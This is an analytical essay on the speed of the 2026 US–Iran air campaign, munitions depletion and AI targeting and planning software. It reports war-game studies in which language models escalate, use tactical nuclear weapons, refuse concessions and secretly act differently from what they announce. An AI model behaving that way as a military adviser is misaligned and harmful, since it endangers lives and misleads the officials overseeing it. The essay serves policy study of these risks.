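Suppose Iran's leaders needed three days to agree on a concession and get it to Washington. US forces would strike about 1,000 more targets in that time at the average American pace of 340 a day, compared with about 60 at the pace of the 2025 campaign in Yemen.

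But a fast force can also pause, so the danger comes from keeping up a high pace without interruption. If a force strikes 1,000 targets in one day and then waits nine days, it averages 100 a day and the enemy has more than a week to respond. Quick targeting could even make such pauses safer, because the force could resume at short notice.

### How the Iran war widened

On 28 February, the first day of the war, an Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli intelligence had planned the operation together. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf states. Merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz came under attack from 1 March, and on 4 March Iran declared the strait closed.

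Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through the strait. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose above $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126. On 21 April the International Maritime Organization reported that about 20,000 sailors and 2,000 ships were stranded in the Gulf. By mid-October, oil shipments through the strait had recovered to roughly 82 percent of their prewar level, but shipping still cost much more than before.

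More countries and armed groups joined in. Israel and the Lebanese group Hezbollah resumed fighting in March. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran after it struck their territory. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen launched an offensive in September, and by late November they had repeatedly hit Saudi oil infrastructure, military sites and transport facilities, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

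In the United States, the Republican Party lost control of Congress in November, and many commentators partly blamed the war's unpopularity and its effect on prices. The Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion. That figure leaves out the extra money drivers, airlines and farmers paid for fuel and fertiliser, mostly because the strait was closed.

### Was there time to read the other side?

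US forces had already struck more than 2,000 targets by the time Iran declared the strait closed, but President Trump had been warned of that risk before the first strike. Iran had partly closed the strait for a short time in February as a warning, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him that an attack could lead to a full closure. He reportedly expected Iran to give in first, and thought that the US military could reopen the strait if it didn't. A slower campaign would only have given him more time to reconsider those warnings.

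The fall in Iranian launches after the fifth day is a better candidate for a missed signal. American strikes continued at several hundred a day, and no public account shows American leaders discussing whether the fall was an offer to de-escalate. Iran was also attacking ships at the time, which made the fall harder to read as an offer.

Slower fighting didn't make the two sides much easier to understand. The April ceasefire was in trouble on its first day because the parties disagreed about whether it covered Lebanon. Iran and the mediator, Pakistan, thought it did, but Israel and the United States denied it. Israel bombed Lebanon heavily that day, and Iran resumed its blockade. The ceasefire lacked the kind of limit Schelling had in mind, one that both sides recognise, and changing the number of strikes per day would not have created one.

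Even in December, the two governments disagreed about basic facts. Iran claimed that ships were hitting mines in the strait every day, while the US military insisted that it was clear. CBS News reported that independent monitors had trouble confirming Iran's claims.

### Threats that were carried out, and threats that were kept

A fast campaign can destroy targets that would have been more useful if the attacker had only threatened them. Once a power station has been destroyed, its owner can't save it by making a concession. Software that ranks targets by military importance won't spare one for its bargaining value unless somebody instructs it to.

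In this war, somebody seems to have held many of them back. In late March and early April, Trump repeatedly threatened to destroy Iran's infrastructure unless it reopened the strait. On 8 April Iran agreed to a ceasefire that was supposed to reopen it. Schelling's theory would predict this sequence, but the sequence is weak evidence that the threat worked. Iran had been under bombardment for more than five weeks, and a few days earlier it had rejected a Pakistani plan for a 45-day truce and offered ten points of its own.

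US forces struck some 13,000 targets in the spring campaign, but they can't have destroyed every power plant and bridge, because Trump was still considering attacks on them in November. The US could therefore still threaten those attacks. A much slower campaign that began with the power plants would have used up that threat within days, so the choice of targets mattered more here than the pace.

The killing of Khamenei is the opposite case. A threat to a leader's life can be powerful, but only while he is alive. Speed played some part, because a leader who survives the first hour of a war will go into hiding, so an attacker who wants to kill him has to do it before any bargaining. But the killing required good intelligence about one man, and a campaign of 20 targets a day could have begun the same way.

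### Somebody who can agree to stop

Killing leaders and cutting communications can leave an enemy unable to surrender or to make its forces obey a ceasefire. Heavy strikes in the first days make this more likely, because the survivors have had no time to reorganise.

Iran's government reorganised quickly. An interim council took over the day after Khamenei's death, and his son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March. A month later, Iran rejected one ceasefire proposal, drafted another and accepted a third. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the memorandum with Trump in June. The United States therefore still had a government to negotiate with after the opening strikes, though the strikes may have changed what Iran's negotiators were willing to accept.

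Iran's leaders may still have had trouble controlling local commanders. Iran had prepared for attacks on its leadership by decentralising its defence so that units could keep fighting without orders from the capital. That helps a country survive a fast opening blow, but it also makes a ceasefire harder to enforce. The truce collapsed on 8 July after attacks on merchant ships, which alone do not show whether local commanders acted on their own or Tehran gave the order. If the commanders acted on their own, this would be a serious drawback of striking at the leadership, whereas an order from Tehran would be evidence that the command system still worked.

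### What happens when the first list runs out

As a campaign runs out of its most obvious military targets, the staff can strike less, wait for new intelligence, or accept kinds of target it had previously ruled out. Faster strikes bring that choice forward, so leaders have less time to end the war before facing it. A list of 4,000 acceptable targets, for example, would last 40 days at 100 strikes a day but only 10 days at 400.

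*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives a reason to worry about letting language models make this choice. In 90 simulated conflicts, three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) acted as governments and picked targets. A score for the civilian deaths they would tolerate rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models were publicly available and had not been adapted for military use. Their tolerance rose during a crisis, but the result doesn't show that a shrinking target list caused the increase.

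When US forces had mostly run out of targets around the strait in July, American leaders considered widening the war to energy and nuclear sites but halted the bombing instead. In Gaza, by contrast, the Israeli army had loosened its rules on whom it could target.

### The case for a fast, overwhelming blow

A slow war has its own risks. Each extra day gives allies another chance to join, a missile another chance to hit the wrong building, and politicians more dead to avenge. If the chance that a war widens is the same every day, then:

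- chance that it has not widened after T days = (1 − daily chance)^T

If a war has a 2 percent chance of escalating each day, a 39-day war stays contained 45 percent of the time and a 12-day war 78 percent of the time. The shorter war is safer even if its intensity triples the daily risk, and loses its advantage only when that risk rises above about 6.4 percent. These risks are invented, but they show why someone who worries about escalation could sensibly prefer a heavier attack.

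The argument depends on the blow ending the war. The Twelve-Day War of 2025, which included American strikes on nuclear sites, ended quickly. The 2026 war began at more than ten times the pace and was still going on nine months later. The main difference may have been the aims. A government can accept losing some nuclear facilities and stop fighting, but it has less reason to stop if it thinks its enemies mean to destroy it, and the 2026 war began with the killing of the head of state.

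The 2026 war also widened too early for a quick victory to prevent it. Iran hit the Gulf states almost immediately and closed the strait within five days. To prevent this, the opening strikes would have had to end the war, or disable most of Iran's drones, mines and coastal missiles, in less than a week.

Bombing didn't remove the threat to shipping later, either. About 27 merchant ships came under attack in March, when American strikes were at their heaviest. In the first 11 days of October, when the United States was striking far less, at least 12 came under attack, a slightly higher rate. Iran evidently needed only a small part of its forces to keep the strait dangerous. International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that in early December Iran was stepping up these attacks and had disabled some vessels, while American aircraft were hitting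 air defence and cruise missile sites along the coast.

### Shortages can restrain or provoke

A country that has fired its missiles quickly may be less able to escalate. General Caine's warning about interceptors in July was one of the arguments against the larger offensive, so the shortage probably helped to keep the war limited. This is hardly a success for the fast campaign in March, but it does mean that depleted stocks can limit a war as well as widen it.

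The same shortage can tempt an opponent to escalate. If Iran's leaders believed that the United States couldn't protect its bases through another long exchange of missiles, they would have less to fear from attacking ships. They may have believed this, but they also had other reasons to keep pressuring the United States, including the American blockade of their ports.

A shortage of interceptors can also push a side to strike first, because destroying launchers saves interceptors. If both sides reason this way, each has a motive to attack first, even if neither wants a war. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The United States could face this problem in a crisis with China.

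### War games at machine speed

Researchers have tried to study speed and escalation directly, mostly with war games and ordinary chatbots. The experiments described here didn't test Maven or any other targeting software that militaries use. That software ranks targets, and people decide whether to widen a war.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports an exploratory war game involving AI and autonomous weapons. Players showed resolve through how much autonomy they gave their systems, and the speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

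In Schelling's terms, the players were tying their own hands. Handing a weapon over to a machine makes a threat more credible because its owner may not be able to call it off, but that also makes backing down harder. The game shows that this can happen, but it was exploratory, so it can't show how often it would. It also concerned weapons that act by themselves. If people approve each strike, they can still stop, though a hurried staff may not. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions both dangers: "flash wars" between fast autonomous systems, and planners who rely on recommendations they can't examine.

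### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. Each day, the models chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination, and scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

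None of the models significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, or 156 percent (the paper gives 256 percent by mistake). Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent or less of the actions of models with safety training, but around 7 percent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which had no such training.

These models are now several generations old, and the design gave some countries conflicting goals from the start. Actions also took effect without delay, so the experiment couldn't compare a fast campaign with a slow one.

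Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, to test simple ways to reduce escalation. They lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and in other runs prompted it to consider risk or de-escalation before acting. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
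|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the aggression in the earlier experiment came from its settings. But scores still rose over the 14 days in every version, and the experiment didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model could score well by giving everything away. Fewer than 50 extra words can make a model less aggressive, so 50 different words might make it more aggressive.

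### Deadlines and nuclear threats

Payne's study is more relevant to time pressure. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Sometimes the simulation replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

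At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95 percent). The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Payne also notes that the models had trouble with Clausewitz's culminating point and usually pressed on when they could have consolidated their gains.

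Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine were open-ended. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all of those it played against other models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175, around the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, above a threat of all-out nuclear attack. It seems to have escalated further when it faced certain defeat on a known date than when it was losing slowly.

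This may apply to a fast campaign, which can also convince an enemy that it has to act now or lose the chance. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as the imminent fall of a regime, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The games also rewarded winning, and a model that has to win a game may behave differently from one that advises a government.

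In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but chose to use them in less than 2 percent.

The two results are closer than they look. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns and two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, at least one nuclear strike would occur in 47 percent of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the opponents, the stakes and the demand to win. Wording alone had a smaller effect. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear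 threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points.

Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions, so we don't know whether officers would have chosen nuclear threats more or less often than the models. They mention an earlier war game about a US–China crisis, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, and on escalation all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A hurried planner who asked only once would not know that the model might have answered differently. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same fictional crisis and varied only the language, and some recommended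 a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

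## Can planning software be made to count slow constraints?

In one of those experiments, adding fewer than fifty words to a model's instructions cut its escalation score by more than half. Planning software might likewise use fewer scarce missiles if its designers built in an incentive to conserve them. Companies, researchers and military commands are working on parts of this problem, and armed forces could also change their procedures without new software.

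### Planning a month of strikes at once

Andy Markoff was in effect estimating a shadow price for weapons when he fought near Mosul with the US Marine Raiders in 2016. There were thousands of possible targets and few weapons available. He told Military Times (2026) that he had to keep weapons ready in case a more dangerous target appeared, and that this was "all math I was doing in my head".

Markoff's company, Smack Technologies, now sells planning software called Omega. A commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects units and boundaries. Omega proposes which targets to strike over a month or two and in what order, and lists the pros and cons of each option. Staff can revise the plan as new intelligence, weather forecasts or inventory lists arrive. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports that the software combines classical planning algorithms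 with small models, some of which learn by trial and error.

Planning the whole sequence of strikes could save missiles. For example, a monthly plan can delay striking a warehouse until the third week, when a cheap bomb will do instead of a cruise missile.

The public evidence for Omega consists of Markoff's account and a 14-minute demonstration video, and neither shows that the software saves munitions. In October, US Special Operations Command agreed to a prototype worth up to $7.5 million. No public test has compared how many missiles staffs use with and without the software. Smack also markets Omega as fast. According to The Next Web's *Smack Technologies raises $61m*, Omega generates targeting options within minutes and repairs a disrupted plan in seconds.

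Omega's planning horizon is also a problem. An announcement by Smack Technologies gives the longest horizon as six months, but a Tomahawk takes three years or more to replace. If a six-month plan assigns no value to leftover missiles, using them in the final week carries no penalty. The usual remedy is to assign a value to each missile left at the end, but someone has to supply that value from outside the plan, and public descriptions of Omega don't mention one.

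### Deciding where to keep supplies

An earlier decision is where to station aircraft, fuel and munitions before a war. Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, simulate 20 such assets at five real bases in the Pacific and Indian Oceans. The assets wear down at every step, and the planner can move, resupply, maintain or leave each one. The score is:

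- posture efficiency = readiness × share of bases occupied ÷ log(sustainment cost + 2)

A simple "greedy" planner fills the most valuable bases first. The improved planner first reduces each base's value by the threat to it, averaged over several scenarios:

- adjusted value = average over scenarios of [ value × (1 − threat) ]

It scored 3 to 20 percent higher than the greedy planner when some bases were in more danger than others, and the same when the threat was similar everywhere. Random placement also beat the greedy planner, by 25 percent, but only because the score, which is a rough proxy, rewards having at least one asset at every base.

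Norris and colleagues then add an enemy who watches where the assets go and shifts its attacks, and a "robust" planner designed to account for this. Against an enemy who sees everything, the robust planner scored 158 percent higher than the ordinary one in the case where planning started from a very low estimated chance of attack. But in two of the other three cases, it scored about 60 percent lower because its repeated adjustments ended in a bad plan.

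The simulation leaves out the constraint that matters most for missiles, which is a limited national stock that factories take time to replenish. Each resupply adds two units for the same penalty, however many the force has already drawn. The logarithm also makes each further resupply count for less. If nothing else is penalized at that step, the first resupply cuts the score by almost two-thirds and the tenth by under 3 percent. For a scarce missile, the penalty should rise as the stock shrinks. Computing time probably wouldn't prevent a better version, since these planners took less than a millisecond even with 200 assets.

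### Joining supply data to the target list

Planning software can't account for a missile's scarcity without knowing how many are left. In *To win, US must eliminate gap*, Dougherty wrote before the war that units calculated their consumption by hand and passed the figures upward, and that resupply plans then stayed fixed for the whole planning cycle. She proposed that ships' launchers report every missile they fire. Dougherty runs Govini, a company that stands to gain from such projects, but GAO's finding that the Pentagon did not regularly check its central munitions database supports her concern about munitions tracking.

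US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo around the world, connected some of its data to Maven during the Iran war. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that the command seated data scientists beside its operations staff, who brought them problems as they came up. The team had to deliver a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, and built about 33 tools in two weeks. One picked out diplomatic cables about access to bases and airspace. Another took about 15 seconds to show the commander, General Randall Reed, what had moved in the past day and how much was late, which used to take four or five people hours.

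This account comes from Transcom's own chief data officer, Ryan Samuelson. His examples concern transport, and none of them affected which weapon a targeting staff chose. Much the same is true of the logistics data in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's AI chief. Stanley named two databases his office had linked during the war, one that tracks air cargo and passengers and another that tracks patients. He also mentioned a tool for "sustainment and risk" at Indo-Pacific Command, but gave no results.

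Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that by September Cameron Stanley was saying the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. His office is working to add supply-chain, readiness and budget data to Maven. A 90-day picture would show a staff that it was about to run out of a weapon. But at recent rates the factory delivers fewer than 50 Tomahawks in 90 days, so the picture would leave out most of the years of shortage that follow. The picture would also need to show when the stock would recover.

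Better logistics can make it easier to use up supplies too quickly. A local shortage slows a campaign, and software that quickly finds supplies elsewhere removes that limit. Reed said in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics* (2026) that Central Command was getting help from Indo-Pacific Command, mainly with fuel. The Pentagon later moved weapons from Asia as well. If the software shows only the region that receives the supplies, it will not show the shortage in the Pacific.

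The data can also go out of date suddenly. Taylor (2026) reports in *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* that the US Navy lost access to fuel infrastructure in the Middle East after Iran struck back, and had to rethink how it supplied ships at sea. Reed said his command never plans around "a single point of success", which is a sensible rule for planning software too.

### Rewarding a system for keeping options open

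All these methods need somebody to list the downsides that matter. AI safety researchers have looked for a way to avoid writing that list by hand. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that damage matters partly because people may want to do something else afterwards. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, nobody can put flowers in it later.

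Their agent therefore receives its ordinary reward plus an auxiliary reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks:

- auxiliary reward = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)
- Vᵢ(s) = average of γ^Nᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from its current state s. Because γ is slightly below 1, a task that would take longer is worth less, and an impossible one is worth nothing. β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. D is a scaling factor that gives most weight to the state in which the current task ends.

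An older method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting point. This fails when the task requires an irreversible action, because the agent then loses the reward whatever it does and has no reason to limit further damage. For example, a Tomahawk cannot be recovered after launch, so the agent would lose the same reward for firing ten as for firing a thousand.

The researchers tested the idea in small grid puzzles. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who eats it. In others, the agent can break a vase or push boxes into places where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run.

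| Auxiliary reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Boxes trapped, two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain future-task agent took the sushi off the belt because eaten sushi is no use for later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They prevent it with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The value of a future task becomes γ^max(n, n′), where n and n′ are the steps needed from the actual state and from the baseline state. The agent then gains nothing by saving the sushi, because the person would have eaten it in the baseline. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when each action has only one possible result, but leave open the case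 where results are uncertain.

The method is still far from usable for planning a war. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, and a neural-network approximation trapped about one of the three.

### From vases to missiles

In a munitions version, a future task would be a later crisis that needs a certain number of missiles, and N would be the number of months until the stock is large enough. Suppose a force has 100 cruise missiles and 100 guided bombs, and the crisis would need 60 of either. Factories make 2 cruise missiles and 20 bombs a month, and γ is 0.95 per month.

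| Fired now | Months until 60 cruise missiles are in stock | Value of the future task | Months until 60 bombs are in stock | Value of the future task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.86 |

The first 40 of each weapon don't lower the auxiliary reward. After that, the reward falls quickly for cruise missiles and hardly at all for bombs. The method is attractive for this problem because the difference comes from the production rates, so nobody had to set a penalty for each weapon.

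Someone still has to choose the future tasks and their probabilities. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible goal as equally likely, which would make a crisis that needs one missile as likely as one that needs a hundred. They suggest learning the probabilities from human feedback, but the people giving it would still have to guess about the next war.

Choosing the baseline is harder still. Most of the Patriots fired in March count against the campaign if the baseline is that the United States never attacks Iran, but they count for much less if the baseline is a war already under way, because Iran would have been launching missiles anyway. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to others. Without one, the sushi problem returns, because software rewarded for keeping magazines full could recommend letting incoming missiles through.

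They recommend comparing the agent's state with the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start, not just since the previous step. This applies well to planning software. If the software compares each day's stock only with the stock expected from the day before, a shortage already on its way becomes part of the baseline, and the software gets no reward for averting it.

In their experiments, β was the highest value that still let the agent finish its current task, which puts the current task first. If the task is to strike every target on a list, the reserve is whatever is left over, so whoever writes the list also sets the reserve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which concerns AI systems that care for others, instead puts a constraint first and has the agent pursue its own objective within it. A force using this approach would set aside 60 cruise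 missiles and plan the best campaign it could with the other 40.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related method that replaces the fixed weight with one the system adjusts as results come in, with guarantees on how often the system breaks a limit. This might suit daily quotas, since a staff gets feedback on them every day. It is much less promising for a reserve against China, because a country may learn only once whether it kept enough.

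### Rules that need no new software

Planners could set an allowance for each scarce weapon in each phase of a campaign. If the public estimates are right, an allowance of 600 Tomahawks would have covered the first 16 days against Iran, and somebody would have had to justify most of the later launches. Staffs might rush to use up their allowance before a phase ends, as offices do with money at the end of a financial year, so they should be able to carry unused missiles over to the next phase.

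Such budgets could also be built into software. Markoff says that Omega's local copies work within limits set by higher headquarters, even when communications fail. A missile allowance could be one of those limits.

A simpler rule would match the weapon to the target. The newsletter *Special Forces Advance Tech and Ops* recommends "exquisite munitions for exquisite missions", and Stanley told Congress that firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone was a losing equation. Crews would still need permission to break the rule when a drone is heading for a radar and no cheaper weapon can reach it.

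The wartime rationing of bunker-busting bombs suggests that such limits are practical. They also have a drawback, since Iran later regained access to most of its underground missile sites.

Planned pauses would give analysts time to assess results, but the enemy would use the same time to dig out its launchers. After ten days, the air force in the earlier example has 3,000 unassessed strikes, which would take its analysts a month to clear. In a three-day pause they could check only 300. If they chose those 300 at random, they could still estimate the share of successful strikes to within about six percentage points, which is accurate enough to decide whether to continue.

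At each pause, commanders could judge the campaign by a measure tied to its aim. For the bombing around the Strait of Hormuz, that might be the number of merchant ships that pass safely each week. This is a better measure than the number of coastal targets destroyed, but Iran could manipulate it by letting ships through for a week to win a longer pause.

To protect the reserve, a logistics officer could also have the right to object when a plan exceeds its missile budget, and a named senior commander would then have to sign for the extra missiles. CSIS figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the Patriot stock at about 2,200 before the war and under 827 in early August. If the threshold for objecting had been half the prewar stock, US forces would have crossed it by roughly the April ceasefire, three months before General Caine reportedly warned the president.

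An officer responsible only for the reserve will tend to object too often, but will soon stop objecting if commanders always overrule them. Urgent strikes also can't wait while the officer and commanders argue. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that people must know when to question a machine's recommendations. They would also need to know when to question a recommendation to hold fire.

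### What an enemy could learn from a reserve

Early in the war, Caine called further details of the weapons supply "an operational security matter", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Seeks to Quell Weapons Concerns, as White House Crafts Iran Supplemental*. Such secrecy makes it harder to include stock levels in everyday software. Many people use Maven, and if it showed a precise price for each missile, any spy among them could estimate how many were left. A few broad price bands would reveal less and would usually be precise enough.

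An enemy that learns about a reserve can exploit it. Suppose Iran knew that American crews fired two Patriots at each incoming missile and would stop once they had used half of the 2,200. It would need to launch 550 missiles to reach that point, after which it could attack freely. It launched more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war. Keeping the limit secret would prevent this, but a secret reserve does little to deter China.

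Crews under attack can't be expected to hold fire to save interceptors for a later war that may not happen. A reserve line for interceptors should therefore trigger earlier decisions, such as moving people out of exposed bases, firing fewer interceptors at each missile or ending the campaign. Cruise missiles can have a firmer limit, since the attacker usually chooses when to use them. Even that limit needs an exception, because a country could lose its current war by saving its best missiles for a later one.

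### Decisions for political leaders

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Brazil's armed forces in which AI agents would point out shortages of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, while general officers and the defence ministry would make all strategic decisions. Nobody has tested the design, but this division of work makes sense for reserves too.

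Software can calculate that replacing 300 more Tomahawks will take a year and a half at 200 a year, but it can't determine whether reopening a strait is worth that delay, how much risk to accept in the Pacific, whether Ukraine or a Gulf state should get the next Patriots, or how much success is enough to stop. If a program contains numbers for these things, whoever entered them made a political judgment, and that person may have been a contractor or junior officer with no authority to make it.

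Elected leaders can also get the numbers wrong. A president who believes that the missile supply is virtually unlimited would set the value of conserving a missile close to zero, and the software would apply that value to thousands of strikes. Congress could check such assumptions in closed session before a war, when there is time to argue about them.

No leader can review 340 strikes a day. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes AI systems that preserve people's power to pursue their own goals. It predicts that such a system would ask for confirmation before irreversible changes, but only a suitable number of times. In a bombing campaign, it could ask when the force is about to cross a reserve line, take missiles from another region or start on a new kind of target.
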